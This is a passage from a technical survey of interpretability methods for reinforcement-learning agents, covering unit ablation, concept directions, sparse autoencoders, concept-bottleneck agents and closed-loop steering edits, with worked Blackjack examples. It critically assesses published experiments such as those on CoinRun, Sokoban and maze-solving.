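### Selective units and important units

A unit is selective if its activation differs sharply between one kind of situation and the rest. Selective units are easy to label, but Morcos and colleagues (2018), cited in *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020), found that easily interpretable units are not necessarily more important than others. They also found that networks that memorise their training data depend more on highly selective units than networks that generalise well do.

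Meyes and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in agents that balance a pole on a cart, swing a pole up on a cart, or swing up a pendulum. They trained the agents with DDPG, in which one network (the actor) outputs a continuous action and another (the critic) estimates its value. They then set blocks of neighbouring units in the actor to zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer at a time.

The balancing agent generally performed as well as before with up to half of its first hidden layer removed. Removing even a small part of the second hidden layer, the penultimate layer, sharply reduced the return on both cart tasks, but the pendulum agent lost little performance with a third of that layer removed. Some removals improved performance, perhaps because the missing units had been counteracting others.

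The evidence on selectivity was mixed. After removing units, Meyes and colleagues measured how strongly each remaining unit's activation correlated with the agent's action. Returns were generally higher when these correlations were weak on the two cart tasks, but when they were strong on the pendulum task. Each task had only one trained agent, and the smallest edits removed blocks of 15 or 20 neighbouring units, so the results are weak evidence about any single unit. The blocks were also arbitrary groups, because neighbouring units in a fully connected layer have nothing particular in common.

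Norton reports an edit to a single unit. One Pong agent with random image layers used only three of its 64 units. The table gives each unit's Fisher ratio, which compares how much its average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. A ratio near zero means the unit's activation alone hardly distinguishes the actions.

| Unit | Fisher ratio | Correlation with the agent's value estimate |
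|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

When Norton set unit 54 to zero, the agent's score fell from 19.4 to 7.4. The unit was therefore important even though it was barely selective for actions. Norton explains this by saying that it encodes value. The network's policy head, which chooses actions, and its value head, which estimates future reward, share the same hidden layers.

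The value head cannot explain the fall in score, because it helps to train a PPO agent but does not choose actions during play. Norton switched the unit off after training, so the edit could change the score only through the policy head.

The evidence that unit 54 specialises in value is also weak, because unit 42 correlates with the value estimate almost exactly as strongly. Norton adds that the three units together predict 99.3% of the variance in that estimate. But a flexible enough predictor should get close to 100% whatever the three units encode, because the network computes the estimate from this layer and the other 61 units are almost inactive.

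A unit with a low Fisher ratio can still affect the policy, either in combination with other units or by supplying a steady level that the rest of the network depends on. Suppose an agent moves up when A − C is positive and down otherwise. Unit A is 4 in states where the agent should move up and 2 where it should move down, while unit C is always 3 and so carries no information about the action. Setting C to zero makes A − C positive in both cases, so the agent always moves up. Setting C to its mean changes nothing. Repeating Norton's edit with unit 54 set to its mean would show whether the agent depends on the unit's variation or only on its usual level.

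The same question arises for a Q-network unit that is active in most states, such as Blackjack's unit 6, labelled "sum is not 9, 10 or 11". Each 1.0 of activation in this unit raises the value of sticking relative to hitting by 0.267. If its activation were a steady 1 on the hands its label covers, setting it to zero would make the agent hit on 17 against a nine, where the value of sticking is only 0.131 higher. But because the edit would remove a nearly constant push towards sticking, it would not show whether the network uses the label's distinction between sums of 9, 10 or 11 and other sums.

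### Unit edits in a labelled Q-network

None of these studies edits a unit in a Q-network whose units have concept labels. Jiang and colleagues label the units of Q-networks but report changing only the input states. Meyes and colleagues edit units in trained agents, as does Norton, but those units have no concept labels and the agents do not choose actions by comparing Q-values. Huang and colleagues connect units to concepts and edit them in a language model, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do the same in image classifiers. The results for Blackjack units 28, 13 and 17 are calculated predictions.

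Anyone with the trained Blackjack network could replace these predictions with measurements. Setting each of the 64 units to zero in each of the 280 states takes 17,920 edits, and testing every single-unit interchange between two different states takes about five million. After recording the activations, the experimenter needs only a few multiplications and additions per edit.

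## Editing groups of units, directions or built-in concepts

A network can spread a concept over many units, which researchers call a distributed representation. Switching off 64 units one at a time can miss such a concept. Training does not prevent the spreading, because two units that each add 0.4 to a Q-value have the same effect as one unit that adds 0.8.

One unit can also respond to several concepts. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. In Blackjack, for example, a high hand and a weak dealer card are both reasons to stick, so a unit that responds to either can raise the value of sticking. Some sharing is unavoidable when a network represents more concepts than it has units.

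### Two units that share a concept

Suppose a Blackjack network has two penultimate units, M and N. Unit M has an activation of 1 when the hand is 17 or more. Unit N has an activation of 1 when the hand is 17 or more or the dealer shows a five. Each active unit raises the value of sticking relative to hitting by 0.8, and the constants favour hitting by 0.5. The table gives the Q-value of sticking minus that of hitting, so the agent sticks when the number is positive.

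| Hand | No edit | M off | N off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against a nine | +1.1 (stick) | +0.3 (stick) | +0.3 (stick) | −0.5 (hit) |
| 14 against a five | +0.3 (stick) | +0.3 (stick) | −0.5 (hit) | −0.5 (hit) |
| 14 against a nine | −0.5 (hit) | −0.5 (hit) | −0.5 (hit) | −0.5 (hit) |

On 20, the agent still sticks when either unit is off, so an experimenter who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither is necessary. On 14 against a nine, inserting either unit's activity would raise the gap to +0.3, so the same experimenter would conclude that each is sufficient.

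Switching off both units removes the concept "17 or more", and the agent hits on 20. But it also hits on 14 against a dealer's five, where the concept was already false. This off-target effect comes from the other concept that N helps represent.

### Effective rank and dormant units

How often Q-networks share concepts in this way is an empirical question, and two measurements of the penultimate layer bear on it. One is the effective rank, which counts the directions along which the layer's activations mainly vary. To compute it, an experimenter puts the activations for many states into a matrix Φ, with one column for each of the d units. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d of this matrix measure how far the activations extend along each of d perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

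srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). If a layer of four units had singular values of 70, 29.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two would make up 99.5% of the total, which exceeds the 99% threshold, so the effective rank would be 2.

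Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs on fixed sets of recorded Atari play. The effective rank fell during training, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. In such a layer, most units' activations would be closely predictable from those of other units, so removing one of these units would leave much of its information in place.

The cause appears to be bootstrapping, the use of the network's own earlier estimates as training targets. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced those targets with the returns the agent actually received, and the effective rank did not collapse. It still collapsed when they reset the network to new random weights before each round of fitting, so a bad starting point does not explain the collapse.

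Not all DQNs have a low rank, though. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports an average effective rank of 449 out of 512 in agents that had collected their own training data over 10 million frames of DemonAttack. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* studied agents trained on fixed data. According to Sokar and colleagues, such agents lose rank with prolonged training.

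Even a high effective rank would not show that each unit has its own concept, or that the important directions line up with single units. Effective rank depends only on the singular values of the layer's activations, which stay the same when a rotation mixes the units.

The other measurement looks for units that do almost nothing. Sokar and colleagues give each unit a score:

score of unit i = (average activation of unit i) / (average activation of all units in the layer)

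A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. With τ = 0.1, a dormant unit has at most a tenth of the average unit's activity. Sokar and colleagues plot the share of dormant units but don't give numbers. In DQNs, the share rose steadily during training, and faster with more updates per step of play. In an image classifier, the share fell with fixed labels but rose when they reshuffled the labels during training. They conclude that the rise is mainly caused by the constantly changing training target.

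Sokar and colleagues also removed dormant units during training, and the agents performed as well as before. They set τ = 0, which selects units that were inactive throughout the sample, so removing these units could not have changed the agent's choices in those states. The finding is mainly about learning, since it suggests dormant units rarely become useful later.

At a higher threshold, a unit classed as dormant can still affect the action. If a unit has an activation of 5 in 0.5% of states and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.025. In a layer with an average of 0.5, its score is 0.05, which makes it dormant at τ = 0.1 even if it determines the action in those states.

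Clamping a dormant unit to a high value is a poor test of its role. The unit still has output weights, but training probably changed them little while the unit was inactive. Clamping the unit could therefore change the action through weights that don't affect ordinary play.

Rank and dormancy also change as training continues. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that value-based agents lose the ability to learn good policies as they cycle through a series of Atari games. An experimenter would need to measure both properties on the exact network to be edited. This is easy for Blackjack, where the activations for all 280 states fit in a 280-by-64 matrix.

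### Choosing a group of units

If a concept is spread over several units, the obvious fix is to edit them together. In the penultimate layer, the units' effects on each Q-value add up, so an experimenter can predict the effect of editing any group.

For a hand of 20 against a dealer's nine, the true gap is 1.609 in favour of sticking. Three of the labelled units, 28, 6 and 60, favour sticking and have labels that are true of this hand. Unit 28 supplies 0.437 of the gap. Jiang and colleagues do not report the other two activations, but if both were 2.0, unit 6 would supply 0.534 and unit 60 would supply 0.240. Switching off all three would then leave a gap of about 0.40, which comes from units without published labels, and the agent would still stick.

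The layer has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible groups of units, but finding the smallest group whose removal changes the action only requires sorting the units. The experimenter multiplies each unit's activation by the difference between its output weights for sticking and hitting, ranks the units by the result, and removes them from the highest down until their total exceeds the gap between the two actions' Q-values. With more than two actions, the experimenter repeats this for each rival action and keeps the smallest group.

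This procedure finds the units that keep the action from changing, regardless of their labels. If most of them had labels about high hands, that would support an explanation in terms of high hands. Choosing the group by its labels and then measuring the effect would be a stricter test, because the choice would not depend on the outcome.

### Editing along a direction

A concept may also correspond to a pattern across the whole layer, with some units rising and others falling. Experimenters look for such a pattern with a linear probe. They record the layer's activations in states where the concept is true and states where it is false, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights form a vector v with one number for each unit, often called a concept activation vector. Experimenters usually scale it to length 1.

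To push the network towards the concept, the experimenter adds a multiple α of this vector to the activations φ:

φ′(s) = φ(s) + αv

Each Q-value then changes by α times the dot product of v with that action's output weights wₐ:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α (wₐ · v)

The added term does not depend on the state, so adding a fixed multiple of v in the penultimate layer has exactly the same effect as changing the constants bₐ. Suppose α is 1 and the dot product is 0.25 for sticking and 0.05 for hitting. The edit then raises the value of sticking relative to hitting by 0.20 on every hand. Against a nine, the agent would now stick on 14 and 15, where hitting is better by 0.112 and 0.072, but would still hit on 6, where hitting is better by 0.250.

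A fixed bonus for sticking, which involves no concept, would produce the same choices on all 280 hands, although an experimenter who had labelled v "17 or more" might count the agent's sticking on 14 as a success. If the vector were added in an earlier layer, it would pass through more ReLUs, so its effect on the Q-values could differ from state to state.

An interchange intervention along a direction does depend on the state. It gives the layer the amount of v that it has in another state s′ and leaves all perpendicular directions alone:

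φ′(s) = φ(s) + [v · φ(s′) − v · φ(s)] v

Setting one unit to its value in another state is a special case where v is 1 for that unit and 0 for the others.

### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe requires someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any concepts. It is a small separate network that experimenters train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It turns each pattern of activations φ into a longer list of numbers z, called features, and then tries to rebuild φ from them:

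z = ReLU(Eφ + e)

φ̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants e and c to reduce

‖φ − φ̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active for any one state. Experimenters hope each feature will then respond to one concept, even if every unit in the original layer responds to several. They still have to label the features and check the labels.

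Column dⱼ of D gives feature j's contribution to the reconstructed activations φ̂. Changing the feature by Δ adds Δdⱼ to φ, so the Q-value of action a changes by Δ(wₐ · dⱼ). The experimenter should add Δdⱼ to the original activations φ, not to φ̂. Otherwise the reconstruction error also changes the Q-values. In a game such as Seaquest, where the Q-values of the two best actions differ by about 0.04 on average, a small error alone could change the chosen action.

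Another problem is that the tasks are small. In Blackjack, an autoencoder with 280 or more features could assign a separate feature to each state. The features would be as sparse as possible and the reconstruction could be perfect, but none of the features would be a general concept.

*Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to encode the agent's input and trains a DQN on the resulting code. Agents trained on sparse codes were not systematically worse than those trained on dense codes, although they seemed to do worse on two of the four tasks. This shows that a DQN can learn from sparse features, but not that a sparse autoencoder can find the concepts inside a trained DQN. Researchers have also edited sparse features in robot control policies.

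### A direction that works through an unused route

An interchange along a direction can change the output as if it had changed a concept, even though the network does not normally use that direction to carry the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this false success in language models.

The misleading direction is a mixture of two others. One, the disconnected direction, differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call it dormant, a term unrelated to the dormancy of units, since a dormant direction can involve very active units. The difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the experimenter moves the activations along the mixture. This also moves them along the dormant direction, which changes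 the output.

For example, a Blackjack network might have three penultimate units, E, F and G. E and G are both 2 on hands of 17 or more and 0 on others, while F is always 1. E has equal output weights for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The Q-value of sticking minus that of hitting is 0.8F + 0.8G − 1.3, so only G makes the agent play 20 and 14 differently. The table shows what happens when an experimenter inserts values from a hand of 20 while the agent holds 14.

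| Direction inserted | E | F | G | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | hit |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | hit |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | hit |
| G | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1.1 | stick |
| E and F in equal parts | 1 | 2 | 0 | +0.3 | stick |
| E minus F in equal parts | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | hit |

Editing E or F alone does not change the action, but editing the mixture makes the agent stick because it raises F to 2, a value that F never has in play. An experimenter who tested only the mixture would conclude that the network stores "17 or more" in the mixture.

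In the last row, the effect of E plus F is +0.8 and that of E minus F is −0.8, so the two cancel in ordinary play. Makelov and colleagues also describe the illusion as a pair of directions whose effects normally cancel. An experimenter could check for it by measuring the effects along a full set of perpendicular directions, which would reveal the direction that cancels the first.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model completing sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They used DAS, a method that searches for a direction that produces the desired change in output. The direction seemed to encode the position of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role, so the method can succeed.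 However, a search based only on the change in output cannot distinguish the two cases.

This illusion can easily arise in a Q-network's penultimate layer. In the Blackjack network, the choice depends on a single direction in a 64-dimensional space, the difference between the output weights for sticking and hitting. The 63 directions perpendicular to it cannot affect the choice. With four actions, as in LunarLander, at least 61 directions do not affect it. A search for the direction that best controls a Blackjack agent would tend to return the difference between the output weights, whatever concept the experimenter had in mind.

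### Finding a concept and finding a place to edit

The same problem arises when experimenters change weights. Researchers had earlier traced facts in language models, such as which city a landmark is in, to particular layers, then changed those facts by editing the layers' weights. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged this reasoning. According to the paper, a successful edit does not by itself show that edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger, that the edit has to be made in that place, or that it is the best place to edit. In Makelov and colleagues' summary of the result, an edit can work whether or not the fact is present in the edited weights.

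These edits are rank-one edits, which make the layer add a fixed vector to its output in proportion to how much of one chosen direction its input contains. As an explanation, Makelov and colleagues show that inserting a value along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit. The edit can therefore activate a pathway that the model did not use before, and it does not need a stored fact to modify.

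A simpler version of this is possible in a Q-network. Raising the constant for hitting by 0.20 would make the Blackjack agent hit on 17 against a nine, where sticking is better by only 0.131. The constant is the same for every hand, so it holds no information about the player's sum, but changing it would still change the agent's action.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the converse question of whether a successful edit is evidence that the model stores something in the edited place. A successful edit to a Q-network's output constants is clearly not such evidence. Evidence about location has to come from the network's behaviour before any edit, such as the share of a natural change in the gap that passes through a unit.

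### Agents that decide through concepts

Another approach builds concepts into the agent, which avoids having to search for them. A concept-bottleneck agent computes a list of concepts from the state, then chooses its action using only that list.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) presents SCoBots, agents with built-in concepts, for nine Atari games. A program extracts the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. Fixed functions then compute relations such as distance and speed, and a small network trained with PPO chooses actions from them. Finally, a decision tree replaces this network so that a person can follow each decision threshold by threshold. On all nine games, the SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better.

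The decision tree for Pong showed that the agent relied on the height of the opponent's paddle, which has a correlation above 0.99 with the height of the ball, and largely ignored the ball itself. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBot and the ordinary deep agent dropped to the level of random play. They then removed the opponent from the objects available to the SCoBot, and the resulting agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible. This is a practical success for concept-based control, but it changes what the agent can learn from rather than editing a finished network.

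Removing a concept from the list does not always remove the information. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations but kept the object positions, agents with decision trees did worse on six of the nine games. Agents that kept the neural network did noticeably worse on only one, because a network can recompute a distance from two positions. An agent with a neural network may therefore still respond to its distance to the ball after someone deletes "distance to the ball" from the list.

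The designer also has to decide which concepts to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice. They call a concept decision-relevant if the agent would confuse states that need different actions without it. To measure this, they define the distance between two states as the largest difference between their Q-values for any one action. The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between two states for which all the concepts have the same values. For a discount factor γ, an agent that uses the concepts as well as possible loses at most

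2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with an agent that sees the full state. With γ = 0.99, this is 20,000 times the error, so it guarantees little unless the error is tiny.

The distance can also be large when two states have the same best action. In Blackjack against a nine, sticking is worth −0.423 on 17 and 0.758 on 20, a distance of 1.181, but a good player sticks on both. The single concept "17 or more" is enough to choose the action on these two hands, but not to estimate its value. Raman and colleagues' selection method, DRS, accounts for both choosing actions and estimating their values.

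DRS was tested with PPO agents on five tasks. When the agent received the true concept values, DRS gave the best results on four tasks, with a reward 159% higher than the best alternative's on CartPole and 5% higher on Boxing. In another test, a simulated user corrected a random half of the concepts while an imperfectly trained agent was running. After these corrections, reward with DRS was 87% higher than with the alternatives on the navigation task MiniGrid, 40% higher on CartPole, 4% higher on Pong and 0.5% higher on Boxing.

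Even if correcting an agent's concepts improves its performance, the agent may still behave unpredictably when someone steers it by setting a concept to a false value. A correction replaces a wrong value with the true one, which brings the agent's information closer to the real state. Setting a false value may produce a combination of concepts that describes an impossible state.

### Clusters as concepts

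*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a direct test of overriding concepts. Pravetz trained agents to play Go on a 7 by 7 board, then froze the part of each network that turns a board position into a vector of 128 numbers. The K-means algorithm grouped these vectors into 64 clusters, which serve as the concepts. Pravetz then trained a new policy that receives only the position's cluster number.

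To test the concepts, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the cluster number in each with five alternatives in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 trials. Pravetz concludes that the concepts cause the agent's behaviour and are not merely correlated with it.

This is true, but the design guarantees it. Apart from any restriction to legal moves, the new policy's only information about the board is the cluster number, so replacing one cluster with another must change the move whenever the two lead to different moves. Swapping a whole penultimate layer succeeds for the same reason. The 69.4% rate measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. Pravetz also reports a p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶, which is about what a test against a rate of 50% would give, but the rate would be 0% if the cluster number had no effect.

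The test also applies to the new policy, not the original agent's decisions, and the two may choose different moves in the same position. For an agent first trained as a DQN, the new policy won 64.1% of games and the original won 54.5%.

In a second, more informative experiment, Pravetz tested each cluster by having the agent play random legal moves whenever a position fell into it. The unmodified agent won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

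| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves in this cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Cluster 47 was the most common, but cluster 16 mattered far more. One possible reason is the action gap. If many moves are about equally good in the positions of cluster 47, playing a random one costs little. A count of how often a concept is true is therefore a poor guide to its importance. (Pravetz also reports that three clusters improved the win rate when removed, which is impossible if the agent already won every game.)

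However, win rates against this opponent are a weak measure of strategy. Another agent, trained to imitate GnuGo, put every position into the same cluster, so its policy received the same input throughout the game. It still won 98% of the time.

The clusters also depend on the random starting point of the K-means algorithm. Pravetz repeated the clustering with three seeds on the same data and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The average ARI was 0.214. Pravetz argues that the underlying structure is more stable than this because the normalised mutual information was 0.587, but that measure is not corrected for chance. Differences in cluster numbering cannot explain the low ARI either, because the index only compares which pairs of positions are grouped together. A person who named cluster 16 after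 studying its positions might find no matching cluster with another seed.

The approach failed completely on Breakout, where one agent's reward fell from 15.1 to 0.3 per life, the same as for random play. Pravetz attributes the failure to clusters that group frames that look alike but require opposite moves, depending on where the ball is heading. An override would still affect such an agent's actions, but the agent would have no useful behaviour to steer.

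### Names and leakage

A concept bottleneck ensures that the chosen action depends on the listed concepts, but not that each concept responds to the property in its name. Suppose a designer trains a network to estimate the ball's height in Pong and uses the estimate as a concept. In ordinary play, the network could get almost the same answer from the opponent's paddle. Overriding "ball height" would move the agent's paddle in the expected direction whichever object the network relied on, so finding out which requires an input intervention, such as hiding the opponent.

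SCoBots largely avoided this problem in the experiments because a program read the objects' positions from the game's memory. For Raman and colleagues' imperfect agents, a network predicted the concepts from images, with at least 95% accuracy on three of the four tasks and 85% on CartPole. A network with high accuracy in ordinary play could still rely on a substitute that usually agrees with the concept.

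Another problem is leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. This can happen when the value is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose the concept "the ball is above the paddle" is 0.95 when the ball is far above and 0.60 when it is slightly above. A policy could learn to move up only when the value is over 0.8. A person would read both values as "yes" and could not explain why the agent moves in one case and waits in the other. Setting the concept to 1 by hand would always make the agent move up, because the policy would treat the ball as far above.

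Rounding each value to 0 or 1 prevents this, and Raman and colleagues define their policies on such yes-or-no values. Information can also bypass the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier concept-based agent with an optional extra layer that passes other information to the part that chooses the action. A policy with this layer could learn to ignore the named concepts, so an experimenter would have to override them and measure the effect, as with the units of an ordinary Q-network.

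## From one changed decision to behaviour over an episode

The edits described so far act on a single state. The experimenter changes a unit, the network picks an action, and the test ends. Someone who wants to steer an agent would leave the edit on while the agent plays. Each action then leads to a new state, where the edited network chooses again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

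An edit left in place for a whole episode can do more harm than one applied in a single state, even in Blackjack. If the network's Q-values are near the true ones, switching off unit 28 ("sum is 17 to 21") makes the agent hit on 17 against a dealer's nine. This lowers its average return by 0.131 if it plays well afterwards. But if the unit is still off and the next card is an ace, the agent holds 18, where the edited network rates hitting very slightly above sticking. The agent hits again, which lowers its average return by another 0.433. One card in thirteen is an ace, so leaving the edit in place lowers the average return on a hand of 17 by 0.131 + 0.433/13, or about 0.164.

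A similar sum gives the cost of an edit in any task. Let V(s) be the value of state s under best play, and let Q(s, a) be the true value of action a in that state. If the edited agent starts in state s₀ and takes action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, then

V(s₀) − (edited agent's expected return) = average over runs of Σₜ γᵗ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Each term in brackets is the difference in value between the best action and the one the agent took, so it is zero whenever the agent takes a best action. The formula holds because Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the expected reward at step t plus γ times the expected value of the next state. When we add up the terms, every V except the first cancels, leaving only that V and the rewards.

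This sum is over the states that the edited agent reaches. An experimenter who counts mistakes only in states from the original agent's play may miss the worst ones. In Blackjack, it is easy to avoid this by checking all 280 states, but an edited lander may fly into states unlike any used to score the labels. For example, an edit that delays the lander's corrections could often leave it tilted at high altitude, where the two published labels for unit 41 disagree. The other 63 units in the layer would also respond to the new states, in ways that nobody has checked.

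### An error in 2% of steps

Suppose an edit causes an unintended action in 2% of steps, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The average episode contains four unintended actions. If the steps were independent, only about 1.8% of episodes (0.98²⁰⁰) would have none. So an edit that works as intended in 98% of single states could still disturb almost every episode.

In practice the steps are not independent. Consecutive states are similar, so an edit that changes the action at one step will often change it at the next, and unintended actions come in runs. An unintended action also changes which states come next, and the edit may cause more errors in those states. The table compares three patterns in 200-step episodes.

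| Pattern of unintended actions | Average number per episode | Episodes with none |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% of steps | 4 | 1.8% |
| 40 steps in a row in one episode out of ten | 4 | 90% |
| 2% of steps until the first one, 20% after it | 31 | 1.8% |

The first two patterns have the same error rate per step but affect very different numbers of episodes. In the third pattern, an experimenter who tested the edit only on the original agent's states would find an error rate of 2% and expect four errors instead of 31.

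An edit can also make a Q-network without memory get stuck. The network always takes the same greedy action in the same state, so if the edit makes it choose an action that leaves the state unchanged, such as waiting in a maze, it will repeat that action for the rest of the episode. In other cases an error hardly matters, because the agent corrects it at the next step. Finding out which happens requires running whole episodes with the edit active.

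### Edits that produced a predicted outcome

Researchers have run such tests on several trained agents, but none of the best-documented tests edits the penultimate layer of a DQN. One of the clearest, from 2020, used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent must reach a coin while dodging moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws. The agent was a convolutional network trained with PPO, and the researchers tried to make it blind to one kind of obstacle at a time.

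In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found directions that respond to particular objects. They then changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored one of these directions, v. To do this, they multiplied the weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and keeps the rest. Each direction was close to a single channel, so the edit nearly amounted to switching off one channel for good. If the labels were right, the edited agent should fail more often at the chosen obstacle and no more often elsewhere. The researchers ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed.

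| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 13.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% | 6.09% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 32.35% |

The buzzsaw edit had the effect expected from its label, with no visible off-target effect. The other edit was less precise. The researchers report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but the number of levels failed because of enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97. Enemies can turn round, so some of these failures may involve enemies that the agent didn't notice while they were moving left.

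In the last row of the table, the agent could not see the buzzsaws at all, so this row gives the effect of complete blindness to them. The edit produced about 39% of that effect. The researchers could not get much above 50% without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The edited layer was far from the output, and the researchers chose its directions by their contribution to the network's value estimate. Choosing directions this way would be risky in a Q-network's penultimate layer, where a unit can raise every Q-value equally without changing the action. The design of the test can still be used there. For the LunarLander unit labelled "both legs touch the ground", an experimenter could predict that switching it off will change how the agent fires its engines after touchdown but not during flight, and then count the changes in each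 phase.

In a second experiment, researchers predicted an agent's route through a whole episode of Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with three recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one step to the next. They trained linear probes to read two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either concept can also take the value "never".

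Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's plan by adding a probe's vector to the activations for a square. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The unedited agent took the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a vector pointing towards the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

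| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that a concept can control behaviour in a closed loop. The predicted outcome covered the whole episode, and the agent could reach it only if the edit left the rest of its skill intact. However, the random vectors also succeeded in about 30% of cases in most conditions. Each level offered only two routes, so an edit that disrupted the short one could sometimes leave the agent on the long one. Results for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five random probes, so some random vectors must have worked far better than others.

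The success may be partly due to the choice of concepts, which describe the agent's own future moves. A probe that predicts where the agent will go may be detecting a decision the network has already made, and changing that decision should change the behaviour. A label such as "dealer shows 7 to 10" describes the state of the game and is not directly linked to an action.

Bush and colleagues' method would not work in the penultimate layer of a DQN, where adding a fixed vector only adds a constant to each action's Q-value, the same in every state. They applied their edits to particular squares, and the network went on computing with the result. Their strict definition of success would still suit any agent, which must reach the goal in the way the edit was meant to produce.

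### Edits that depend on the state

Other edits worked in some situations and failed in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a convolutional network that another team had trained with PPO to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it is somewhere else, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 that seemed to mark the position of the cheese.

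Mini and colleagues used an interchange intervention to test whether these channels carry only the position of the cheese. They replaced the channels' activations with their values from another maze, which should matter only if the cheese is in a different place there. Across 200 mazes, they measured the most likely action at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The replacement changed that action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place. It also changed the action in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, which is an off-target effect.

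The off-target share looks larger when the measure covers every free square in the maze. Averaged over 30 mazes, the action probabilities shifted by 1.26 percentage points when the other maze had its cheese in a random place, and by 0.88 points, about 70% as much, when the cheese was in the same place. With 11 other channels chosen at random, the shifts were 0.54 and 0.60 points.

Mini and colleagues also tried to send the agent to places they chose. They changed only one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, setting a value in channel 55 to 5.5, and this often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they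 edited all 11.

The geometric mean makes paths of different lengths comparable, but it does not show how errors accumulate. If every step of a 10-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole path only 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it could still reach the target by a longer route. The average also combines squares that are easy and hard to reach, and the edit was less successful for squares far from the agent's usual path to the corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location outside the 11 channels.

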